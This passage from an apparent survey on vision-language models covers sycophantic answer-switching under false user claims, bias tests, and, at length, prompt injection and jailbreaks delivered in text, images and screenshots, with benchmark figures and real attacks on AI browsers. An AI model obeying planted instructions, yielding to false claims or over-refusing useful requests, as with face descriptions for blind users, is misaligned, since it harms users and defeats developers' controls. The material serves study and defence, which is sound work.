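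Zhang and colleagues conclude that argument works best on open models and repetition on commercial ones. Among the commercial models, though, repetition worked best only on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. It was the least effective approach against Gemini 2.5 Flash and slightly less effective than argument against GPT-4o mini.

The design makes the models look somewhat less reliable than they are. Every model started at 100%, so any inconsistency could only lower its score. The researchers also stopped asking a question once the model had got it wrong, so a model could never recover in a later round. A model that randomly got 5% of its remaining questions wrong in each round would end at about 81%. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's final score, but the weaker models scored far lower. A comparison group in which the user only asks the model to check its answer would show how much of the drop comes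 from the false claim.

It is also unclear whether the messages changed how the models interpreted the picture. Each message told the model which option should be the answer, and the model had to reply with one of the options. It could not object, so it may have chosen the user's option to follow instructions. However, InternVL3-8B often gave the wrong option a high probability after it switched, which suggests more than mere compliance.

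A short instruction to examine the image carefully and answer according to it helped a little, raising the four commercial models' average accuracy after one round by 4.4 to 8.6 points. Within each model family, larger models resisted persuasion better. That evidently doesn't make them better at noticing when an image contradicts prior knowledge, such as a chicken with a third leg, since Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL tended to do worse on such images than smaller ones.

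Agreement with the user is a familiar problem in text-only models. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) gave such models descriptions of users and their views, and found that larger models were more likely to give the answer a user would prefer. Many of the questions asked for opinions, so there may have been no correct answer for the models to abandon. *The Earth is Flat because...* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a closer parallel to ConText-VQA. It used persuasive conversations to misinform text-only models, and partly inspired the four kinds of message in ConText-VQA.

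So models can give in to a user's false messages without an image, but these studies can't show whether an image makes this more or less likely. Testers could find out by replacing each photo with a written description, such as "the highest bird is flying", and sending the same false messages. If accuracy fell just as far, the form of the evidence would make no difference to how often the models give in. A larger fall with photos would suggest that the models rely less on pictures than on text.

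### Questions that invite a stereotype

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a well-established test of how text-only models answer questions that the evidence can't settle. It gives a model a short story that leaves out a fact, then asks about that fact. For example, the story might mention an old man and a young man, and the question might ask which of them was forgetful. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. Other versions of the story supply the missing fact, to test whether the model still answers with the stereotype when the fact contradicts it. The text-only models of the time often relied on stereotypes when the fact was missing.

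Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind ConText-VQA, tried to bring out similar answers from vision-language models in *B-AVIBench*. Their results are now mainly of historical interest. They tested 14 open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, on 55,000 questions that had to be answered with only "yes" or "no". They asked whether a given job suits men better than women, and whether a person in a picture could be poor, prone to crime or artistic. They also asked whether pictures were violent or sexual and whether they showed weddings or funerals, which tests recognition more than prejudice.

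LLaVA scored 100% on the unsafe pictures and on the weddings and funerals, but 2% on the questions about race and 3% on those about gender. A model that answered yes to nearly everything would get about the same scores if, as seems likely, the right answers were mostly yes in the first two sets and no in the others. LLaVA also scored 2% for each of the three racial groups, so there is no sign that the person's race affected its answers. The wording is also a problem, because the literally true answer to "Could the person in the image be poor?" is yes for anybody.

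In a test for racial bias, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini Pro Vision rated Black people as about 30% more likely to be poor than white people. But they had collected separate photos of each group from the web, so differences in clothes and surroundings could also have affected the ratings.

To rule this out, *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the person in each photo. The researchers used an image editor to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people in six occupations, covering five racial groups and two genders. Clothes, pose and background stayed nearly the same. Gender and race were recognisable in 97.9% of a checked sample, though the facial expression changed in about 12% of the pictures.

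They then asked questions in three formats. In one, the model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary from a job title, a short biography and a portrait. Each biography appeared with every portrait for that job, so a difference between groups had to come from the portraits. The researchers measured it as

gender gap = average salary for male versions / average salary for female versions − 1

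Changing only the face could shift the recommended salary, but the size and direction of the shift depended on the model and the job. Gaps are percentage differences between average recommended salaries, so averages of $66,000 and $60,000 would give a gap of 10%. The largest racial gaps were for chief executives, where some models recommended much less for people who weren't white. Gender gaps were usually smaller.

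Researchers showed each model only a portrait and asked it to estimate the person's salary or education from multiple-choice options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus and Llama 3.2 90B all gave higher salary estimates for men. In one check the gap was 12.9%, and it was still 11.2% when the researchers counted only pictures whose edited gender matched the body in the original photo. Education estimates were less consistent, with GPT-5 and Llama giving higher estimates for women and Qwen giving higher estimates for men.

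The third format produced the most extreme results. The model saw two versions of the same person and had to choose who seemed to earn more, who seemed better educated, or whom it would be more comfortable asking for directions. It usually chose men as the higher earners and women as safer to ask for directions. In 79% of the pairings between groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same group as the higher earner more than 90% of the time.

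However, the prompt for these pairs instructed the model to imitate how people in society might judge by appearance, even if the judgments reflect stereotypes. Doing this well shows that the model can reproduce stereotypes, but not that it applies them unasked. Chen and colleagues report that the results were stable under other wordings. Even so, the salary recommendations are better evidence of bias, because that prompt doesn't request stereotypes.

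The salary test has a counterpart for text-only models. In *"You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin"*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) studied hiring and salary recommendations by changing the candidate's name, which can signal race and gender much as a face does. Both kinds of model can therefore receive information that leads to bias. However, someone can delete a name from an application, while a portrait shows the face even if the text doesn't mention it. A fair comparison of the two effects would need the same model, the same biographies, and names and faces that signal race and gender equally clearly.

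### Whether forced answers create the bias

Some models tested in B-AVIBench gave neutral answers when the prompt allowed them, for instance that being a chef suits both men and women. Zhang and colleagues report that these models "inevitably" gave biased answers when the prompt required a single word. One objection is that the single-word format creates the bias it is supposed to measure.

The objection is weaker for the job questions, because a model asked whether a job suits men better can say no. GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision scored above 90% on these questions, so the format didn't make biased answers inevitable. The objection is more serious when every permitted answer is a guess, as when a model must choose between "male" and "female" for a person whose gender isn't visible.

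In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, with the person's face hidden or missing, and had an annotator remove any picture with visible signs of gender. They then asked four open models either to describe what the person was doing or to guess in one word whether the person was male or female. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four models for five of the occupations.

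| Occupation | Women among US workers | Descriptions that stated a gender | Forced guesses of "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 0–2% | 100% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 0–45% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 0–8% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 0–35% | 88–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 0–8% | 12–40% |

The question format made all four models state a gender, which three of them had almost never done in their descriptions. But that doesn't explain why they chose "male" for nearly every hairdresser. They weren't simply following job statistics, which would have favoured "female". The question mentioned "male" first, which may have contributed, but word order can't be the full explanation because the models mostly chose "female" for makeup artists.

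Bias also appeared without a forced choice. In free descriptions, LLaVA-1.6 described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as men, although women make up about 86% of cleaners in the United States. The image generator may have given some figures a male build that the annotator missed. Marin-Llobet and colleagues got similar results with real photographs, but only for construction workers and medical staff, and with just ten pictures for each.

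Other experiments suggest that the format isn't the main cause. When Chen and colleagues let models add a short reason to their multiple-choice answers, the answers stayed largely the same. Vo and colleagues asked for a number in most of their questions, which left the models free to give the right one, but they still mostly gave the familiar answer. Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a five-legged animal has four legs, and accuracy on the altered pictures was 25.11%. Those questions would be weak evidence by themselves, because "yes" was wrong for every altered picture and a model that always agreed would have failed them all. The counting questions rule out automatic agreement as the explanation for most of the errors.

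A forced format does exaggerate how often a bias would appear in ordinary use. The share of biased answers is

share of biased answers = share that commit to an answer × share of those that are biased

When InternVL2.5-8B described the hairdressers, it never stated a gender, so it never wrongly assumed that one was a man. When it had to guess, it always chose a gender, and it said "male" 92% of the time. The first result is more relevant to an app that writes captions. The second is closer to what would happen if software used the model to fill in a required field on a form. Refusals also affect what a test measures. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of their paired comparisons, mostly because the model had declined to choose, so their results describe only the cases where it answered. Testers could reduce these problems by offering "can't tell" as an option, as BBQ does, and by changing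 the order of the options.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also looked for the source of the male default inside the models by comparing the hidden states of the image tokens with lists of male and female words. For occupations such as florist and hairdresser, the hidden states leaned toward the female words in the middle layers, but this leaning faded or reversed in the last layers. Removing a gender direction from the image tokens in one middle layer of Qwen2-VL-7B cut its guesses of "female" for nurses from 65% to 30%, so the leaning affects the answer.

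When the same model received only the name of an occupation, such as nurse or florist, the female leaning grew stronger toward the last layers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the associations originate in the image encoder rather than the language backbone. The fading seems to need an image, but it happens in the backbone's layers, so the encoder can't be the only part involved. The text comparison also covers only the hidden states of one model. Comparing answers would require describing the same faceless hairdresser in words and asking the model to guess the person's gender.

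## Prompt injection in text and in images

In prompt injection, unlike in the experiments described so far, the words that steer the model can come from someone other than the person asking the question. The words may be in an email, a web page or a photograph that the user only wants the model to read.

Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro studied the simpler form of prompt injection in 2022. Developers were building applications that appended the user's text to a fixed instruction, such as one to correct grammar. Perez and Ribeiro found that a user who typed an instruction instead of the expected text could make GPT-3 stop doing the developer's task or reveal the hidden prompt. Researchers now call this direct prompt injection.

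Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, when applications had begun to fetch web pages and emails for a model to read. The attacker doesn't need access to the application, only to something the model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a job seeker who hides a line in their CV telling a recruiter's model to approve them.

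### Where injection and jailbreaks overlap

The table compares the typical cases.

| | Who writes the steering words | Who is usually harmed | Which rule the model breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | People outside the conversation | Don't give harmful answers |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The company that runs the application | Keep to the developer's task |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The user | Take instructions only from the developer and the user |

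One message can belong in more than one row. If the developer's prompt forbids advice on weapons and a user's message gets the model to ignore that rule, the message is both a jailbreak and a direct injection. A third party can also hide a jailbreak in a web page.

An injected instruction can be harmless in itself. Users often ask assistants to forward emails, for example, but the same request is an attack if a stranger planted it in the inbox. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) points out that safety training doesn't address this problem, because it teaches a model to reject harmful content, and the problem here is the instruction's source. A model that refuses every harmful request could still obey a planted one that looks harmless.

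### One sequence with no enforced boundary

A language model receives the developer's prompt, the user's question and any retrieved material as one sequence of tokens. Software usually puts markers between these parts, but the markers are tokens too. Training can teach a model to follow the markers, just as it teaches a model to refuse requests, but nothing in the network forces it to do so.

Databases once had a similar weakness. On a badly built website, a visitor could type a database command into the box for a surname, and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never runs the surname as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent defence, because they don't distinguish instructions from data and only predict the next token.

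The confusion can happen without an attacker. Zverev and colleagues told Phi-3, a small text-only model, to summarise some emails and never to act on requests in them. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked for a reply to confirm receipt, and the model issued the command to send one.

They also proposed a way to measure the problem. Let g(s, d) be the model's distribution of answers when it receives the instruction s and the data d. Take a short extra request x, called a probe, and place it first in the data and then in the instruction:

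separation = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how much the two distributions differ, and the score is its average over many combinations of instruction, data and probe. A model that keeps data and instructions apart should carry out the probe only when it is in the instruction, and so score high, while a model that responds the same way wherever the probe appears scores zero.

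Nobody can calculate D directly, because there are far too many possible answers. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes whose answer is a single word that would hardly ever appear otherwise. In one test, the task is to judge whether a comment about a product is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score is

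separation score = probes answered only as instructions / probes answered as instructions

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instruction, and also answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation score is the share of those 80 that it does not answer in the data, which is 20/80, or 25%. Its utility score, the share of all probes it answers in the instruction, is 80%.

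Zverev and colleagues ran 9,160 such tests, all in text, on nine models from 2023 and 2024, treating the developer's prompt as the instruction and the user's message as the data. They then tried three remedies: a better-worded prompt that says which part is data, a string of up to 20 tokens that an optimisation program chose and added to the input, and fine-tuning, which they could not do on GPT-4. The table covers some of the models and leaves out the added tokens, which raised the open models' average separation only from 37.5% to 44.7%.

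| Model | Separation: plain | Better prompt | Fine-tuned | Utility: plain | Better prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | – | 83.3% | 96.6% | – |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 15.3% | 30.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 69.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 59.7% | 16.5% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 67.8% | 62.3% | 50.0% |

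Without a remedy, every model often answered questions in the data. These scores are somewhat unfair to the models, because developers train them to answer users, and here the user's message served as the data. That explanation doesn't apply with the better prompt, but the open models still averaged only 52.6% with it.

Fine-tuning raised separation above 93% on every open model, but Llama 2 then answered only about one in six probes that were a legitimate part of its instructions. It had apparently learned to ignore extra requests wherever they appeared, rather than to tell instructions from data.

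GPT-4 improved most with the better prompt, though it may have had an advantage because it also wrote much of the test. Even at 95.3%, it answered roughly 400 probes it had been told to treat as data. The probes were harmless questions that nobody had tuned to get past the model, so the score measures ordinary confusion and is weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker.

More capable models from the same family tended to be worse at separating instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suggest that small models skip the stray request because they struggle to do two things at once. If so, this is another case of models being safe partly by accident, because they are less capable.

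*ASIDE* (2025) addresses the problem inside the network. In an ordinary model, a word starts out as the same vector whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. ASIDE rotates the vectors of all the data, so every later layer receives different vectors for the two kinds of text. It reports better separation of instructions and data, even without special safety training. An attacker can't imitate the rotation by typing, but the model still has to learn what the rotation means, so it can still follow instructions placed in the data.

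### The same receipt as text and as a photograph

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a café receipt for an expense claim. The receipt lists a coffee and a sandwich totalling £10.30, and a line printed at the bottom invites customers to write a short review. A good summary gives the date and the total. If the assistant writes a review instead, it has treated data as an instruction.

In the first version, the user pastes the receipt from an email. The receipt's words become tokens in the same sequence as the user's request. The word "write" at the bottom of the receipt starts out as the same vector as it would in the request, so the model has to infer from context that the café was addressing somebody else. A text filter can check every line before the model processes it, and if it flags the invitation as suspicious, it can delete that line and pass on the rest.

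In the second version, the user uploads a photo of the paper receipt, and the photo's vectors join the sequence beside the user's request. The model still has to read the printed words to report the total, and nothing prevents it from acting on them, so the mistake has the same cause as in the first version.

However, a filter that checks only text now receives the harmless request for a summary but not the receipt, which is in the photo. The developer needs a filter that can process images, or software that first extracts the words from the photo. Such software may miss faint or crumpled print that the model can read. To remove the suspicious line, the developer also has to cover part of the picture.

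A photo can also protect the user by accident. If the print at the bottom is blurred, the model may read the total but miss the invitation.

The consequences depend on what the assistant can do, not on whether the receipt is text or an image. An assistant that only writes text produces an unwanted review, which the user deletes. If it can also send emails or make payments, a malicious instruction in a receipt could cost the user money.

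Testers could extend Zverev and colleagues' measure to compare the two versions. They would put the same probe in the user's request, in the pasted receipt and in the photo, and count only the photos whose text the model can read correctly. Otherwise a model that reads text in images poorly would appear to separate instructions from data very well.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

Even if a model can't keep instructions and data strictly apart, developers can train it to prioritize instructions by their source. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed ranking the developer's system prompt first, then the user's messages, then material returned by tools, such as web pages.

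Researchers had mostly studied this ranking in text-only models. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, tested whether the ranking works when an instruction is in a picture. They started with 7,192 text examples, each with a system instruction such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs". The user's request conflicts with that instruction in half of the examples and is compatible with it in the rest. A simple program checks each answer, so training doesn't need a human or a model to judge it.

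They made a second version of the training set by turning each user request into a picture of its text, and a third by mixing the text and picture versions equally. Then they trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL with reinforcement learning, sampling four answers to each prompt and rewarding those that followed the right instruction. None of the training examples was about safety.

The table gives the success rates of jailbreak attacks. In the FigStep test, the picture contains the harmful request as text. The "split" test divides the request between the picture and the text prompt, and the "mirrored" test also reverses the writing in the picture. Rates for the mirrored test exclude prompts the model failed to decipher. In every row except the first, the model had a system prompt with safety rules.

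| | 4B: FigStep | 4B: split | 4B: mirrored | 8B: split | 8B: mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.0% | 29.0% | 11.2% | 13.2% | 24.3% |
| Safety rules only | 13.8% | 27.0% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| Trained on text | 9.8% | 11.2% | 29.2% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
| Trained on pictures | 8.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 19.3% |
| Trained on both | 0% | 5.4% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 15.3% |

Sansoterra and colleagues stress that text training transfers only partially to pictures. On the split requests, however, text training accounts for about 16 of the 22 points that the smaller model gained from mixed training over the safety rules alone, and for six of the larger model's seven. We would expect this if text and pictures share a weakness. On FigStep, text training accounts for only four of the smaller model's 14 points.

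Mirrored writing gave worse results. Text training raised the smaller model's rate, and the larger model did best with the safety rules and no training. That untrained version failed to decipher 22.8% of the prompts, compared with 4.8% after mixed training, so the larger model's rates in these two conditions cover different sets of prompts. Still, learning to rank instructions evidently didn't ensure that the model applied the ranking to words it had to decode first.

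The smaller model needed training examples of requests that conflicted with the system prompt, as well as pictures. When Sansoterra and colleagues trained it only on pictures whose requests were compatible with the system prompt, it still gave harmful answers to 22.6% of the split requests.

The training also had drawbacks. On a text-only jailbreak test, the larger model with the safety rules answered 91.2% of harmless prompts without the training, 87.2% after mixed training and 77.6% after text training. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82.6% to 79.1% with mixed training. In some failures, the model correctly identified the conflict in its written reasoning but still broke the rule in its answer. The judge model's labels matched human labels 80% of the time, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

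For the receipt, the largest gap is that the tests covered only conflicts between the developer and the user. The system prompt told the model to treat instructions in pictures as part of the user's input, so a model that learned this well would give the café's printed line the same rank as the user's own request. To protect against indirect injection, the model would have to give a lower rank to words that the user supplied but didn't write. That rule is hard to define because users sometimes want the model to follow those words, as when someone photographs a worksheet and asks the model to do the exercises.

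Other researchers train models on the indirect injections themselves, but the number of attacks in the training set is a poor guide to how well the model resists new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH. They used two automated tools to attack a small text-only model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained it on the successful attacks. New attacks hijacked the model trained on one tool's 7,132 attacks in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks. For the model trained on the other tool's 4,282 attacks, the figure was 11 of 40. Chance could explain this gap, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers blame repetition, since both tools kept rewording a few successful tricks.

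One training method rewards the attacking tool for finding new kinds of trick and teaches the model to check, before every action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a standard set of tasks. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks. The model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before, so resistance to injection doesn't always make a model less useful.

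A filter can interfere far more with an agent's work. The same researchers tested PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags as suspicious. In one test, it blocked slightly more attacks than their method, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks because the discarded documents also contained information the agent needed.

### Limiting what untrusted content can trigger

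System designers can instead assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. David C compares the language model to a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. He recommends safeguards in ordinary software, which behaves the same way every time. He also cites a rule from a public discussion that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose material it is processing.

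For the receipt, a model with no access to email or payments could read the photo and return only a date, a currency and an amount. Ordinary code would check that the amount is a number and enter it in the expense form. The user would have to approve any payment. A stray line of text on the receipt could still make the model report the wrong total, but it couldn't cause an email to be sent, because nothing read from the photo reaches the email program. This protection works for both photos and text, and doesn't depend on a filter recognising the attack.

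Such defenses make agents less flexible. People want agents that can read an email and act on it, for example by paying an attached invoice. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, notes that one solution cited by David C would, as its author admitted, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

A prompt injection can use an AI agent to get around a browser's existing limits. Since 1995, browsers have prevented one website from reading a user's data on another, but an agent that operates the browser can read both sites, as the user can. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes tests by University of Washington researchers on seven browsers with such agents early in 2026. In four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent fetch data from another site, even though the browser still blocked the website's own code from doing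 so.

### Measured rates in agents that read screens

An agent that operates a computer often looks at screenshots, so a planted instruction can reach it as a picture. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the company's tests of the model, gives some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection.

In the computer-use test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and could learn from the results. The browser test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The table shows the results for models that reasoned before acting. The last column shows the results with "auto mode" added, in which one safeguard checks what the agent reads and another can block its actions.

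| Model | Computer use: successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Browser: successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Broken with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

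A model's resistance to prompt injection in one setting does not reliably predict its resistance in another. Mythos 5 was nearly as resistant as Opus 5 in computer use, but attackers succeeded in more than half of its browser scenarios. Some safeguards also worked better than others. Auto mode stopped almost all attacks in the browser. In computer use, the safeguard that checks incoming material cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%, even though the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded rose from seven to eight.

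The rate per attempt can mislead too. Opus 5's 0.54% is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent 0.54% chance, an attacker with 200 tries would have about a 66% chance of breaking any given scenario, including the 13 where no attempt succeeded. An average is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular task.

Attack success rates in computer use have fallen fast. According to VentureBeat, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and within 200 attempts attackers succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the test had 14 scenarios, these percentages would correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios. Five months later, attackers succeeded in only one scenario against Opus 5, which looks like a large improvement, though Anthropic may have changed the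 test in between. Browser figures are even harder to compare over time. Anthropic had earlier reported a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards, far below the 31.5% for its successor Opus 4.8 on the newer test.

None of these numbers measures the effect of images alone. In the browser test, agents encountered the attacks in screenshots or in the page's text, and Anthropic reports one combined rate. To separate the two, Anthropic would have to show the same model the same planted words both as text and in a screenshot.

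The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is more useful for comparing companies. The security company Gray Swan built it with government institutes in the UK and the US and with AI developers. It has 28 scenarios, including computer use, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. According to Anthropic's card, an attacker has a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published the comparison itself, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards, which the rival models may have had.

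Gray Swan later published its own results for newer models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that 15 attacks had a 2.3% chance of compromising Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a 94.3% chance of compromising Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Low rates among the leading closed models therefore don't mean that downloadable models are equally safe.

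Independent results matter more because developers disclose their own unevenly. A VentureBeat comparison found that Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models by spring 2026, and that OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks for GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the newer GPT-6 Sol's resistance at 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect, meaning that about 3% of the indirect attacks worked.

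Researchers have also demonstrated injections against products in use. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak a user's data without the user clicking on anything. Fortune (2025) reported that after OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, researchers steered its agent with a few words hidden in a Google document. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company LayerX got Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and other AI browsers to leak login details. These cases show that attacks on real products can work, but not how often criminals use them.

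### Whether developers can eliminate the problem

The NCSC and OpenAI both doubt that prompt injection can be fully prevented. In December 2025, the NCSC's David C wrote that developers may never fully prevent it the way they can prevent SQL injection. He expects the risk to remain after every available defence, and advises against using language models in systems that can't tolerate that risk. He also warns of a wave of breaches like those that SQL injection caused before websites adopted better defaults.

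Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared the problem to online scams and said it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI had trained a model to attack its own browser agent. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks found this way. OpenAI is more optimistic than the NCSC about how far repeating this process can reduce the risk, but it also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need.

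The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a more hopeful reading of the Opus 5 results, citing no successful attacks in 129 scenarios with safeguards on. That is a strong result, but it comes from a sample. If attackers could break 2% of all such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find none about 7% of the time. By contrast, a fix like the one for SQL injection covers every possible input.

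Saturated tests are weak evidence for the same reason. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* reported that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. That same month, Anthropic's card reported that attackers had a 20% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts.

A low success rate can also affect many users, because one planted text can reach many agents. If a web page hijacked one agent in 10,000 and a million agents read it, about 100 users would be affected. The NCSC's argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future model with an enforced boundary. For now, only a limit outside the model that stops it from making payments can guarantee that a line in an email or a photograph won't trigger one.

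## What developers and investigators report from deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far sent prompts straight to a model. A product such as ChatGPT adds filters, and the company can restrict or close users' accounts, so the product may stop a request that the model alone would answer. Users also ask for things that testers don't think of. Developers describe some of this in the system cards they publish with new models.

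### GPT-4V and the risks that pictures add

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) is an early example, and its results are now dated. In internal tests, GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, refused forbidden text requests as well as its base language model did, though OpenAI gives no figures. This fits the inheritance argument, because if the refusals carried over, the gaps in them probably did too. It doesn't prove the argument, since the two models could have refused equally often but failed on different prompts.

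OpenAI also judged that image input didn't meaningfully change what GPT-4 could contribute to areas such as weapons development, so it reused its earlier assessment of those areas and focused on the new risks. The table lists five of the risks it tested and whether a user would need an image to cause each harm.

| Risk | Is a picture needed? | Result at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a person in a photo | Yes | Refused more than 98% of requests |
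| Drawing unfounded conclusions about a person in a photo | Yes | Refused 100% |
| Finding where a photo was taken | Yes | Usually no closer than the city |
| Illegal advice, with pictures replacing key words | No | Refused 97.2% |
| Screenshots of forbidden text requests | No | Refused 100%, with extra filters |

The question "Who is this?" contains nothing a text filter could flag, because all the risk comes from the photo. OpenAI tested such questions on pictures of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees. In the few cases where the launch model didn't refuse, it named no one correctly.

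This caution can keep useful information from blind and low-vision people. Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for them, built GPT-4V into its app. By September 2023, 16,000 testers were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. They repeatedly asked what the people around them looked like, which a sighted person can see at a glance. OpenAI responded by working on a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone. A laboratory test that counts every refusal as a success would not have revealed this need.

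Unfounded conclusions are answers that neither the picture nor the text supports, such as a guess at which of two strangers is more dangerous. Early versions of GPT-4V often produced stereotypes when testers made them choose between options and explain the choice. OpenAI trained the model to refuse these questions and called this a conservative approach. But a refusal rate of 100% doesn't show that the stereotypes are gone, because they can still affect answers to questions the model is allowed to answer. When testers asked an early version to advise a woman in a picture, it talked about body weight, which nobody had mentioned.

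OpenAI came close to running a paired experiment on requests for illegal advice. It took GPT-4's text tests and replaced up to two words in each prompt with pictures, such as a knife for "kill". Every prompt therefore has a text-only equivalent, but OpenAI didn't publish the rates for the two versions side by side. It also used the same substitution to make training data. If the test prompts behind the 97.2% came from the same process, the model had been trained on this kind of disguise and might do worse on other kinds.

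Screenshots need a different defence, so OpenAI ran uploaded images through software that extracts written words, then checked those words with its existing text filter. The filter can check a screenshot that contains only text, but it can't catch a picture of a knife, which has no words to extract.

GPT-4V usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising hate figures or groups when the user supplied a picture of them without a name. Text-only prompts with lesser-known names could also avoid a refusal. The model may not have connected the picture or the obscure name with hatred, in which case the failures came as much from gaps in its knowledge as from its handling of images.

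### Text and image scores in 2026

OpenAI's recent cards report safety scores for text and for images, but from different tests. The text prompts come from real conversations, which OpenAI chose because its existing models handled them badly. The image tests use forbidden requests that combine a picture with text. OpenAI scores both by the share of answers that don't break its policies, so

unsafe share = 1 − published score

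The table gives the share of answers that OpenAI's own graders judged unsafe. The figures come from two OpenAI cards, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update of 6 August. In each cell, the first figure is for text and the second is for images. In its descriptions of the tests, OpenAI doesn't explain how these graders work. Sol is the family's most capable model, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest.

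| Card | Model | Hate | Extremism | Self-harm | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.5 | 0% / 0.1% | 7.5% / 1.4% | 8.3% / 1.7% | 5.6% / 1.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.8% / 0.1% | 3.8% / 2.5% | 5.5% / 1.1% | 5.2% / 1.4% |
| August | GPT-5.5 Instant (June version) | 3.5% / 0.8% | 5.7% / 1.8% | 6.3% / 6.2% | 3.0% / 0% |
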